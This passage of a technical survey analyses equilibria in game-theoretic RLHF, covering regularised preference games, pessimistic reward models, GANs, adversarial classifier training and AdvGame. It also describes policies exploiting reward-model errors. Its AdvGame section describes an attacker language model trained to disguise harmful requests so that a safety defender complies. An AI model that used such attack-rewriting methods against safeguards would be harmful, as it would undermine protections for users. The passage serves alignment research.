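Two win rates differ by at most 1, so the equilibrium can change the odds between two responses from their odds under μ by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), which is 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. Suppose μ gives a bad response 10% of the time and a good one otherwise, and the good one always beats the bad one. Their win rates differ by ½ against any mix of the two, so the equilibrium still gives the bad response 6.3% of the time at τ = 1 and 0.07% at τ = 0.1.

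### The three-response cycle with a penalty

In the earlier cycle, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. Let a, b and c again be their probabilities, and let μ be uniform. The odds formula becomes

log(a/b) = (0.3 − 0.6c)/τ, log(b/c) = (0.2 − 0.6a)/τ, log(a/c) = (0.6b − 0.1)/τ.

As τ goes to 0, the brackets must also go to 0, which recovers c = 1/2, a = 1/3 and b = 1/6. For other values of τ, we solve the equations numerically. The exploitability below is for the original game, although each policy has zero exploitability in its own penalised game.

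| τ | A | B | C | Exploitability | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (π = μ) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.067 | A |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.320 | 0.324 | 0.064 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.366 | 0.022 | A |
| 0.01 | 0.352 | 0.161 | 0.487 | 0.003 | C |
| No penalty | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0 | Any |

At τ = 1 the penalty dominates and the policy stays close to the reference μ. At τ = 0.1 exploitability has fallen by about two thirds, but the probabilities are still far from those of the original equilibrium. As τ decreases, the share of A first rises, because A does best against the uniform policy, and then falls as C, which beats A, becomes more common. The path from μ to the original equilibrium is therefore not a straight line.

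Recomputing the table by feeding each policy back into the right-hand side of the fixed-point equation works at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 the policies spiral slowly away from the equilibrium. Averaging the old and new log-probabilities at each step fixes this.

### What is left of the 50% guarantee

Write π\* for the regularised equilibrium. The value of the penalised game is still ½, so P_τ(π\* ≻ π') ≥ ½ for every opponent π'. Moving the penalties to the other side gives

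P(π\* ≻ π') ≥ ½ − τ [KL(π'‖μ) − KL(π\*‖μ)].

So π\* still wins at least half the time against every policy that is no further from μ than it is, and more than half the time against any policy that is strictly closer. In particular, it beats μ by a margin of at least τ KL(π\*‖μ). No policy can win more than half the time against an equilibrium of the original game, so the regularised equilibrium π\* is never further from μ than any original equilibrium.

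Against opponents further away, the possible shortfall grows with τ. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) proves a similar result for two-player zero-sum games, with an error proportional to the strength of the penalty. For a uniform reference, *EGPO* shows that setting τ = ε/(4 log N), where N is the number of possible responses, is enough for its algorithm to reduce the original duality gap to ε. With ε = 0.01, τ is about 0.002 for three responses and about 0.0000002 for the 10^5000 responses from the earlier token count.

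These are worst-case bounds, but large shortfalls can occur when a good response is rare. Suppose one response beats all others every time, the others tie among themselves, and μ gives the winner probability e^(−50), which is about the probability of a 100-token response if each token has probability 0.6. By the odds formula, the winner's equilibrium odds are about e^(1/(2τ) − 50). At τ = 0.1 the odds are e^(−45), so the policy practically never produces the winner, and an opponent that always produces it wins nearly every comparison. At τ = 0.01 the policy produces the winner half the time, and its exploitability is 0.25. At τ = 0.005 it almost always produces the winner. For language models, a τ that looks small may therefore leave the policy far from the original equilibrium.

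### A goal or a bias

Ye and colleagues treat the regularised equilibrium as the target, mainly because a preference model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on. Labellers may also be unrepresentative or make mistakes. On this view, τ reflects how much developers trust the preference function, and they usually tune it by trial and error. Policies do move a long way. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma model. Munos and colleagues add that regularisation is useful when μ is known to be safe and the trained policy has to stay close to it.

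The penalty also makes the equilibrium less sensitive to errors in the preference function. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026), which analyses learning from a fixed dataset, shows that the penalty makes the game strongly monotone, so a small error in the estimated payoffs moves the equilibrium only a little. For example, if there are two responses and A beats B in 51% of comparisons, the equilibrium policy without a penalty always outputs A, but if the estimate slips to 49%, it always outputs B. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the same error lowers A's share from 52.5% to 47.5%.

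In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) object that the regularised equilibrium does not accurately reflect human preferences. They accept that a stronger penalty speeds up training, but say it takes the policy further from the original equilibrium. Munos and colleagues bound the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium to the policy after T rounds by 8/(τ²(T + 1)), so lowering the penalty τ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about a hundred times as many rounds for the same guarantee. The guarantee that Wang and colleagues use scales in much the same way when τ is small. Their algorithm keeps the penalty but repeatedly resets the reference so that the policy approaches the original equilibrium. *COMAL* (2024) also proves convergence to that equilibrium.

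The two sides agree on the algebra but differ over how far to trust P. If P comes from a learned model, the penalty seems easier to defend, because the 50% guarantee that is lost held only under that model's preferences. If P is reliable everywhere, as when a program checks answers to math problems, the shift is an error and τ should be as small as training allows. In either case, a claim to have found "the" equilibrium means little without τ, μ and the exploitability in the original game.

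### Penalties other than KL

Any strictly convex penalty makes the equilibrium unique, so the penalty doesn't have to be KL. *RSPO* combines both directions of KL in the penalty a KL(π‖μ) + b KL(μ‖π), with a and b positive. The second term adds b Σ_y μ(y)(π(y) − π'(y))²/(π(y)π'(y)) to the monotonicity condition. This sum is never negative, so the combined penalty is at least as strongly monotone as the first term alone.

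Positive probability for every response is not so general. It depends on the infinite slope of the KL penalty at zero, and a squared-distance penalty, (τ/2) Σ_y (π(y) − μ(y))², has no such slope. In the example where μ gives a bad response 10% of the time, this penalty removes the bad response completely for any τ up to 2.5. (The same τ does not mean the same strength under the two penalties.)

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, ask whether the statistical benefits of KL carry over to other penalties. In their model each response has a vector of known features φ, and

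P(y ≻ y') = g(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y')),

where g is an increasing function with g(z) + g(−z) = 1 and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. That condition makes the preferences antisymmetric but still allows cycles. The A, B, C example fits the model with g(z) = ½ + z, one feature per response, and the winning margins 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 (with signs) as the entries of Θ.

A learner estimates Θ from comparisons and plays the equilibrium of the estimated game. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any strongly convex penalty, the exploitability of this policy in the true penalised game is at most a constant times the squared estimation error. Without strong convexity, their argument gives only a linear bound. The constant grows like 1/τ as the penalty weakens. Their fastest learning rates also assume that the available responses cover all directions of the feature space. The bound does not measure how far the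 penalty shifts the equilibrium from the original one.

### Payoffs that take account of risk

A response that always beats half of the opponent's responses and always loses to the other half has the same win rate as one that ties with all of them. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, change the payoff so that the two can differ. They replace the average of P(y ≻ y') over the opponent's responses with a risk measure R, such as the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. The fixed-point equation keeps its form:

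π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(R[P(y ≻ Y)]/τ), with Y drawn from π.

This generally makes the game stop being zero-sum, because the two players' risk-adjusted payoffs no longer add up to a constant. But if adding c to every outcome adds c to R, the two players' risk-adjusted win rates for a given response differ only by a constant, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Training one policy against itself is therefore still enough. (As printed, the definition of R contradicts itself, since it also requires R to fall when outcomes improve. The results make sense if R rises with the payoff.)

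Horwitz and colleagues state that the equilibrium is unique for every positive τ. However, their proof of strong monotonicity, and with it fast convergence, requires τ to exceed twice a number that measures how strongly the risk adjustment distorts the response to a change in the opponent's policy. A cautious developer would check that τ exceeds this threshold before relying on uniqueness or fast convergence.

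As an extreme example of how risk can move the equilibrium, let R be the worst outcome alone. In the cycle, the worst outcomes are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C, however often the opponent uses each response. At τ = 0.1 with a uniform reference, the equilibrium is 67% A, 9% B and 24% C. Its exploitability in the original game is 0.049, more than twice the 0.022 of the ordinary regularised equilibrium.

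In experiments with language models, Horwitz and colleagues found that the risk adjustment improved safety win rates without a statistically significant drop in preference win rate. They measured these win rates against particular opponents, so the results do not rule out a loss like the one in the cycle. Estimating risk from a few sampled responses also introduces a bias that more training does not remove. Horwitz and colleagues correct for it with a second estimate that tracks the bias. In a small simulated game with 15 samples per step, this correction reduced the remaining squared error from about 10^(−4) to 2 × 10^(−6).

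## Check the game when the opponent is a learned reward or a discriminator

A KL penalty discourages every move away from the reference policy, including moves that the preference data support. A more selective safeguard lets an opponent choose the reward. The policy then maximises its score under the worst reward that still fits the data reasonably well, so it gains little from responses whose value the data leave uncertain. Whether this game has an equilibrium depends on which rewards the opponent can choose. A game against a discriminator may also lack one.

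### The worst reward the data allow

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, define such a game (they are a different group from the one that studied preference cycles). The policy π maximises, and the reward model r minimises,

F(π, r) = η [E r(y) − E r(y') − τ KL(π‖μ)] + L(r), where y is sampled from π and y' from a baseline policy b.

L(r) is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the data. It penalizes the reward model for contradicting the comparisons, and a larger η weakens this penalty. The comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so lowering every reward by the same amount leaves L(r) unchanged. Without the baseline, the reward model could improve its objective this way.

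Consider a single prompt and a response y that annotators have compared only with the baseline response. These comparisons make up a fraction f of the data, and y won a share s of them. If the policy gives y with probability p, the reward model's optimal predicted win rate for y is s − ηp/f. With η = 0.005, the value Liu and colleagues used, a response that won 70% of the time and appears in every comparison keeps a predicted win rate of 69.5% even if the policy always gives it. If it appears in only 1% of comparisons, its predicted win rate drops to 20%. If it never appears, the loss does not constrain its reward, which falls to the lowest value allowed.

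F is concave in the policy for the same reason as the penalised preference game. It is also convex in the reward, because the expected rewards are linear in r and the loss −log σ(z) is convex in the reward difference z (its second derivative, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is positive). Convexity in the reward is useful only if the set of allowed rewards is also convex. If that set is also compact, Sion's theorem allows us to exchange max and min. Liu and colleagues use a similar theorem by Ky Fan, which needs only a convexlike payoff, as in the proof for conversations with several turns.

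### From the exchange to a training loss

The max-min is hard to compute directly, since every candidate policy needs its own worst reward. The min-max is easier because the best policy for a fixed reward is the ordinary RLHF solution, π_r(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ)/Z_r, where Z_r makes the probabilities sum to 1. This policy earns τ log Z_r after the penalty. Solving the formula for the reward gives

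r(y) = τ log(π_r(y)/μ(y)) + τ log Z_r.

Substituting this into F cancels Z_r, because F depends only on differences in reward. Apart from a constant, what remains is a loss in the policy alone:

ητ E[−log π(y')] + L(τ log(π/μ)), with y' from b.

The first term is a supervised loss that trains the policy to imitate the baseline. The second is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues call the combination regularised preference optimisation (RPO) and use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline.

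Minimising the loss gives the policy for the min-max, but the robust policy attains the max-min. Let r̂ be the reward that attains the min-max and π̂ the policy that attains the max-min. If the two values are equal, π̂ and r̂ form an equilibrium, so π̂ is a best reply to r̂. The policy found by minimising the loss is also a best reply to r̂, and the KL penalty allows only one, so that policy is π̂.

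Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which the first beat the second. DPO drives the second response's probability to zero but does not determine how the other two share the rest. One solution gives the first and third a probability of one half each, for an average reward of 0.5, which is below the reference policy's 0.675. The supervised term pushes the first response's probability to 1.

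They also prove a bound on how far the policy falls short of any policy the data cover well. The bound shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, and the proof assumes that the true reward is in the allowed class. The bound's constant factor grows exponentially with the range of rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 5, the bound exceeds 5, the largest possible gap, unless there are more than about 7 million comparisons. For a range of 3, the threshold is about 8,000 comparisons. Both thresholds assume the best possible coverage. One of the two models in the experiments used about 60,000 prompts.

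In those experiments, which used models of about 7 billion parameters, RPO beat DPO in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. GPT-4 judged only 150 examples for each, so the standard error is about four percentage points. RPO also scored slightly higher on two public benchmarks. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with a 1-billion-parameter model. RPO's summaries beat human ones 34.0% of the time, while DPO's did so 38.8% of the time. On a film-review task, RPO scored 93.5 and DPO scored 95.0. The benefit may depend on the model and the task.

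### When the opponent must pick one of two rewards

Suppose there are two responses and two candidate rewards, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the data fit both equally well. Suppose also that the payoff is the expected reward, with no KL penalty for now. A policy that gives the first response with probability p earns p under one candidate and 1 − p under the other. The worse of these is highest at p = ½, so the max-min is ½. But if the reward is chosen first, the policy can always give the response with reward 1, so the min-max is 1. Because the two values differ, the game has no equilibrium.

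If the reward model can mix the candidates equally, the expected payoff is the same as under the average reward (½, ½), so every policy earns ½. Both values are then ½. The average reward can also fit the data better than either candidate. If annotators split evenly between the two responses, the average has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for each candidate.

A best reply can be unsafe even when the values are equal. Always giving the first response is a best reply to (½, ½), but it scores zero if the true reward is (0, 1). Adding a KL penalty with a uniform reference makes the even policy the only best reply.

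A KL penalty does not make up for leaving the average out of the candidate set, though. With the same uniform reference and only the two original candidates, the max-min stays at ½, while the min-max is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.93 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 1, the policy trained against (1, 0) gives the first response 73% of the time, so its worst-case reward is 0.27. At τ = 0.1, it gives that response nearly always, and its worst-case reward is almost 0.

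*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) objects to combining DPO with a supervised loss because the rewards that a neural network can represent generally do not form a convex set, so the exchange of max and min may fail. It gives an example in which, for any sufficiently weak KL penalty, the resulting policy is worse than another policy by at least a fixed amount, whatever the weight on the supervised term. It is unclear how much this matters for large networks, since a reward model flexible enough to approximate the average of any two of its own reward functions would nearly close the gap.

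### Training for the worst-off group

Now suppose the two candidates are the rewards of two groups of annotators. A policy that maximises the worst-off group's average reward again gives each response half the time, and each group gets an average reward of ½.

The list of groups is not convex, but the set of possible weights on them is convex and compact. If the opponent may choose weights, max and min can be exchanged for any finite number of groups, provided the policy may be any distribution over responses. Allowing weights doesn't change the worst case, because for a fixed policy the lowest weighted average of the groups' rewards equals the lowest reward of any group. A developer can therefore keep raising the weight of whichever group is doing worst while training the policy on the weighted average. In the example, picking the worst-off group once and training only for it would instead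 give one group 1 and the other 0.

The groups' rewards must also be comparable. Bradley-Terry rewards are determined only up to an arbitrary constant for each group, which is one reason to measure gains over a baseline. Reward differences are also smaller for a group whose members disagree more or answer less consistently, so that group may look worst-off only because its measured gains are always small.

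A developer can instead guarantee one group a minimum. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximises one reward, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the average of a second reward at or above a floor. The opponent is now a single number λ ≥ 0, the penalty per unit of shortfall below the floor, and the best policy for a given λ is proportional to μ(y) exp((r₁(y) + λ r₂(y))/τ). λ has no upper limit, so its range is not compact, but the max and min can still be exchanged if some policy keeps the average second reward strictly above the floor (Slater's condition). In the two-group example, with a floor of 0.4, τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the policy gives the two responses 60% and 40% of the time, and λ is about 0.96.

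### Worst rewards with a formula

If the set of rewards is simple enough, training does not have to search for the worst one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) considers rewards that are linear in a response's features and whose parameters lie within a fixed distance of the best fit. This set is convex and compact. The worst reward for a policy is its fitted reward minus a penalty that grows as its average features move in directions where the data vary little. The paper argues that its regulariser has the same effect as this kind of pessimism.

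*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces each uncertain reward with

−τ log E[exp(−r(y)/τ)],

where the expectation is over the possible values of r(y). If these follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², the result is m − s²/(2τ). The strength of the KL penalty thus also determines how much uncertainty costs.

This formula scores each response separately, so it can miss the benefit of hedging. For example, if the two candidates are equally likely and we add a third response worth 0.3 under both, the formula scores the first two responses at only 0.07 each when τ = 0.1. With a uniform reference, the policy then gives the third response 83% of the time and has an average reward of 0.33 whichever candidate is true. Splitting its responses evenly between the first two would guarantee an average of 0.5.

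### Generators and discriminators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random noise into samples, against a discriminator, which tries to tell those samples from real data. If the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, the game has an equilibrium in which it does so and the discriminator gives every sample the same score. This is an equilibrium because the discriminator cannot separate identical distributions and the generator cannot gain against a constant score.

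Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, show that the equilibrium can disappear when the generator cannot match the data. One of their constructions has a simple one-dimensional version. The data X follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator outputs wZ + u, where Z is standard normal noise, u can be any number and w must lie between −1 and 1, so its output is always too narrow. The discriminator picks a function D to maximise, and the generator picks w and u to minimise,

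V = E D(X) − E Dᶜ(wZ + u), where Dᶜ(x) = max over x' of [D(x') − ½(x − x')²].

Against the best discriminator, V is the cost of moving one distribution onto the other, charging half the squared distance for each unit of probability. The generator that minimises this cost has w = 1 and u = 0, and the cost is ½. The best discriminator against it is D(x) = x²/4, for which Dᶜ(x) = x²/2. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator's loss is

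V = 1 − ½(w² + u²).

The generator can now lower its loss by shifting all its output to one side. At u = 1 the loss falls from ½ to 0, although the true transport cost between its distribution and the data has doubled to 1. Against the best discriminator for any other starting values of w and u, the loss is concave in u, so no value of u is a local minimum. The game therefore has no local Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair from which neither player can gain by a small change.

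Farnia and Ozdaglar prove related results for the original GAN and for the Wasserstein GAN, which limits how steep the discriminator can be. The direction of the mismatch matters, because the two Wasserstein versions of the game do have an equilibrium if the data have a standard deviation below 1 and the generator's must be at least 1.

Randomising also restores an equilibrium in the one-dimensional game, for the same reason as in the preference game. If the generator keeps w = 1 and draws a new u for each sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, its output has the same distribution as the data.

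Experiments suggest that successful image generators are often not at a Nash equilibrium either. Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three kinds of GAN on two image datasets, then froze each discriminator and kept training the generator. In all six cases, the generator's loss fell quickly while its images deteriorated. Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, found the same result on a third dataset. They also found that the generator's loss curved upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so the generator was not at a local minimum.

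### Proximal equilibrium

A frozen discriminator is an unrealistic opponent, because in training it would respond to a change in the generator. Farnia and Ozdaglar therefore let it respond, but charge it for moving. They replace the payoff with

V_λ(G, D) = max over D̃ of [V(G, D̃) − (λ/2)‖D̃ − D‖²],

and call a Nash equilibrium of this new game a proximal equilibrium. As λ grows without limit, the discriminator can no longer move and the definition becomes that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0 it can move freely, and the generator only has to minimise its loss against the best discriminator. This is a Stackelberg solution, in which one player commits first and the other replies. Every proximal equilibrium for one λ is also one for any smaller λ.

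For the Wasserstein games, Farnia and Ozdaglar measure the distance between two discriminators by the average squared difference in their slopes over the real data. In the one-dimensional example, if the generator shifts its output by u while the discriminator stays frozen, the generator's loss falls to ½ − u²/2. With λ = 1, the discriminator can tilt in response, which raises the loss to at least ½ + u²/6, so the generator no longer gains from the shift. Their theorem, which also covers changes in w, shows that the best generator and its discriminator form a proximal equilibrium at λ = 1, provided the discriminators that are best replies to the possible generators form a convex set, as they do here.

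When Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated the freezing experiment with this payoff and λ = 0.1, most of the trained generators and their images barely changed. Training Wasserstein GANs with this payoff also raised a standard image-quality score, from 4.16 to 4.56 for a smaller network and from 2.52 to 4.23 for a larger one. Sidheekh and colleagues turn the definition of proximal equilibrium into a measure, the proximal duality gap, which is zero at such an equilibrium. Even when the gap is zero, the generator may still be able to improve its payoff against a frozen discriminator.

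### A language model against a learned critic

Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET) trains a reward model against a language model without a KL penalty. In each round, the language model writes 64 candidate responses to a prompt and submits the one the current reward model scores highest. This best-of-n selection replaces a full round of policy training. The reward model then takes a gradient step that lowers the scores of the selected responses relative to those of a reference policy's responses, while still fitting the preference data. Afterwards, a policy trains against the finished reward model.

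Without a KL penalty, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model beat human summaries only 7.2% of the time, because it exploited the model's errors. A policy trained on the PET reward model beat them 40.8% of the time. Ordinary training with a KL penalty reached 40.2%, so PET's advantage over standard practice on this measure was small. In direct comparisons with the six alternatives tested, the PET policy won 50.1% to 72.0% of the time.

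Only some of Farnia and Ozdaglar's conditions carry over to this setting. A language model trained to imitate human text generally cannot match the human distribution exactly, so it also cannot reach the equilibrium with a constant discriminator. PET, by contrast, has no distribution to match. The one-dimensional construction has no direct counterpart in text, because it relies on a generator that can move its output along a continuous line without limit. If a language model can choose any distribution over a finite set of responses, its expected score is linear in its policy, and an equilibrium exists provided the critic's side is convex and compact. When the model is optimized over network weights instead, an equilibrium may not exist, but Farnia and Ozdaglar's theorem does not show that this happens.

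The definition of proximal equilibrium still applies to token sequences, but the theorem that guarantees one exists does not, because it measures the distance between discriminators using their gradients with respect to the input, and token sequences have no such gradients. One could instead compare two critics' scores on a fixed set of responses, but the existence of an equilibrium would then need a new proof. One would also need to check that the critics that are best replies form a convex set.

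PET also reverses the order of moves in a GAN, where the generator commits first. In PET the reward model commits first and the policy replies. PET therefore solves the min-max, which gives a robust policy only if max and min can be exchanged and PET chooses the right policy among the best replies. Xu and colleagues state a theorem that their policy does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy the data cover, without requiring a convex set of rewards. As stated, the theorem cannot hold for every set of rewards. Suppose the candidates are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we add a third response that the data show to be worth ½ under both. With enough data, PET may settle on (1, 0, ½). For large n, its policy then almost always gives the first response, which gets a reward of 0 if the true reward is (0, 1, ½). Always giving the third response would get ½, and the data cover that policy. It counts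 as a best-of-n policy if the set also contains a reward that ranks the third response first, however badly that reward fits the data. A large reward network could probably represent the average (½, ½, ½) and avoid the problem, but that is an assumption about the network.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a parameterized policy against a worst-case reward. It guarantees only that training approaches a first-order stationary point, which need not be an equilibrium.

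A developer can check a trained policy and reward model by freezing the reward model and training the policy further, then freezing the policy and measuring how far the reward model can lower the policy's score while still fitting the data. The pair is near equilibrium only if neither player can gain much. PET's summarisation results show that its policy can train hard against a frozen reward model without collapsing, but not how the policy would perform against a reward model that adapts to it.

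## Check the game when an attacker is trained against a defender

An attacker chooses the input that the defender must handle. In a well-studied version from image classification, the attacker changes a picture in a way that is too small for a person to notice but can make a network mislabel it. In more recent versions, one language model writes prompts and another answers them. Equilibrium proofs for these games often fail because the defender does not observe everything the proof assumes it does, or because the proof uses a property of zero-sum games when the game is not zero-sum.

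### The min-max objective for classifiers

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, train a classifier with weights θ to minimise

ρ(θ) = E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where x is an image, y its correct label, L the classifier's loss and S the set of changes the attacker may make, such as changing every pixel by at most ε. In each round, the attacker climbs the gradient of the loss to find a damaging δ for each image, and the classifier then takes a training step on the changed images.

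For a neural network, the loss is neither convex in θ nor concave in δ, so none of the minimax theorems applies without randomisation. Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments that gradient methods can solve the problem anyway. For each of five images, they started the attacker's search from 100,000 random points and found many different changes to the image with very similar losses. Their best networks were 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on small colour photographs against the strongest attacks they tried. They accepted that an isolated change with a much higher loss could still exist.

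Even an exact minimiser of ρ might not be part of an equilibrium, because an equilibrium also requires that the classifier cannot improve while the attack stays fixed. In ρ, the attacker responds to each choice of θ, so the classifier commits first, as in the Stackelberg solution described earlier. Minimising ρ protects the classifier against every change in S, which is usually what a developer wants.

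### What Danskin's theorem requires

Minimising ρ by gradient descent requires differentiating a maximum. By Danskin's theorem, if S is compact, the loss L and its gradient in θ are continuous, and only one change δ\* attains the maximum, then the gradient of ρ is the gradient of L with δ\* held fixed. The classifier can therefore train on the worst-case images as if they were ordinary data.

But the attacker's search may stop short of the maximum. In an example from *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the attacker maximises max(x, 0)² for x between −1 and 1. The maximum is at x = 1, but the function is flat below zero, so a gradient search that starts there never moves. The classifier's gradient is also zero at such a point, so training stops even though the true worst-case loss could still fall.

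Ties between attacks cause a different problem. Suppose a classifier has two weights, a and b, and two attacks give losses of b + 2a and b − 2a. At a = b = 0 the losses are equal, so both attacks are worst cases. A gradient step of size η on the first loss sets a = −2η and b = −η. The first loss falls to −5η, but the second rises to 3η, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step using the average of the two gradients lowers both losses by η. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports this objection from Latorre and colleagues and follows their approach of looking for the best weighted combination of the gradients at several worst-case attacks.

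The problem is less serious if the loss is convex in the weights. As *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains, the gradient at any maximiser is then a subgradient of ρ. A small enough step in the opposite direction brings the weights closer to a minimiser, if there is one, even when the loss briefly rises. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training because the attacker's search is inexact. It still finds that the method works well in practice, at least against the kind of change used in training.

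### When neither side can randomise

Suppose half of all examples belong to class P and sit at −1 on a line, and the other half belong to class N and sit at +1. The attacker can leave an example alone or move it to 0. It scores 1 for each example the classifier gets wrong and loses 0.1 for each move. If the classifier labels the point 0 as P, the attacker moves only the N examples there. The classifier then does better by labeling 0 as N, so the attacker switches to moving only the P examples, and the cycle repeats. With fixed choices, the attacker averages 0.45 if the classifier commits first and 0.40 if the attacker does. Because these values differ, the game has no equilibrium in fixed choices.

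A classifier that labels 0 as P half the time restores a Nash equilibrium. The attacker's best reply is to move every example, for an average of 0.40. Both classes then appear equally often at 0, so neither label is better for the classifier.

The result depends on whether the attacker faces a penalty for moving examples. Without one, the classifier can always label 0 as P. The attacker loses nothing by moving the P examples along with the N examples, and once it moves both, the classifier has no reason to change its label. Published results differ in a similar way. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) reports that Pinot and colleagues proved in 2020 that no equilibrium exists when both sides are deterministic. That proof assumes the attacker leaves an example alone unless the attack changes the prediction.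 In standard adversarial training the attacker changes every example, and Balcan and colleagues find an equilibrium without randomisation in a game of that kind.

If both sides may randomise, the theorems from the ordinary preference game give sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist. Von Neumann's theorem covers a finite list of classifiers and a finite list of attacks. Glicksberg's theorem covers a finite training set if the loss is continuous and both the weights and the attacker's changes are confined to compact sets. A count of errors needs a separate argument because it is not continuous: an arbitrarily small change can flip a label. If the loss is convex in the weights, as it is for many linear classifiers, only the attacker has to randomise. The payoff is linear in the attacker's distribution and convex in the weights, so Sion's theorem applies when both strategy sets are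 compact.

### How alternating training can fail

A natural training method may fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Balcan and colleagues study a linear classifier with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. Each feature has mean yμ and is independent of the others given the label. The attacker can shift each feature by at most ε. A feature is non-robust if ε ≥ |μ|, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average connection with the label. The classifier minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights.

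Suppose a feature has μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. If its weight is positive, the attacker's best shift is 0.02 against the label, which changes the mean from 0.01y to −0.01y. A classifier trained to the optimum on the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the feature the other way, the mean becomes 0.03y, and retraining makes the weight positive again.

In equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature's mean by only 0.01, to zero, and the classifier ignores the feature. Every shift is then equally good for the attacker, so it has no reason to leave the equilibrium, but it also has no reason to choose that particular shift. An attacker that always makes the most damaging shift moves the mean past zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that this equilibrium exists, that every equilibrium has the same classifier, and that this classifier gives no weight to any non-robust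 feature. They also prove that alternating best replies fail to converge if there are enough non-robust features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

Balcan and colleagues ran a simulation with 2,000 features, in which one robust feature predicted the label 70% of the time and the rest were non-robust. Training that alternated best replies between attacker and defender reached 100% accuracy on unchanged data and 0% under attack. When they instead substituted the formula for the worst attack into the loss and minimised the result directly, the classifier scored 70% with and without the attack, which is the most the robust feature allows. Alternating best replies therefore failed even though this min-max problem was easy to solve.

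In an experiment on telling handwritten zeros from ones, alternating training was about as robust as direct minimisation when the classifier took one gradient step per round. With two steps, its accuracy under attack fell by about 10 percentage points, and with three by almost 20. Danskin's theorem suggests that this happens because the gradient at the worst-case attack is correct only for the current weights, so it becomes less informative about ρ the longer the classifier trains against old attacks. A developer should therefore refresh the attacks often. The proofs cover only linear classifiers and exact best replies, so they do not establish that neural networks cycle in the same way.

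### AdvGame and the case against a zero-sum payoff

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train two separate language models together in a game called AdvGame. Each round starts from a seed, which is a request labelled harmful or benign. The attacker rewrites the seed in two ways, and a judge model fails any rewrite that loses the original meaning. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and gives two responses. The judge picks the response that better deflects the request if the seed is harmful, for instance by offering safe related information, and the one that complies more fully if the seed is benign. The attacker's payoff swaps these criteria, so the attacker is rewarded for compliance on harmful seeds and deflection on benign ones. Both models learn from the judge's choices through the DPO loss, with a KL penalty of strength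 τ = 0.1.

Paulus and colleagues describe an earlier method, Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles with a zero-sum payoff. They object that a zero-sum payoff makes the attacker's task too easy. A meaningless response neither deflects well nor complies, so an attacker rewarded for the defender's failures can win by provoking gibberish, and the defender learns little about disguised requests. With the swapped criteria, the attacker gets no reward for provoking gibberish.

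This makes AdvGame a general-sum game, in which the payoffs need not add up to a constant. The objection to the zero-sum form is about training, since the zero-sum game also has an equilibrium, in which the defender would lose only as much to gibberish-provoking prompts as it had to. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium defender is also guaranteed at least the value of the game against any attacker. AdvGame loses this guarantee because its equilibrium defender is only a best reply to one attacker with particular aims, and an attacker with other aims might do it more harm.

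Paulus and colleagues also object to sharing weights between the attacker and defender, because a model that can write effective attacks is unlikely to be a safe defender. Sharing weights also conflicts with the definition of a Nash equilibrium, which assumes that each player can change alone. When the two roles share weights, changing one generally changes the other.

### Is the AdvGame equilibrium unique?

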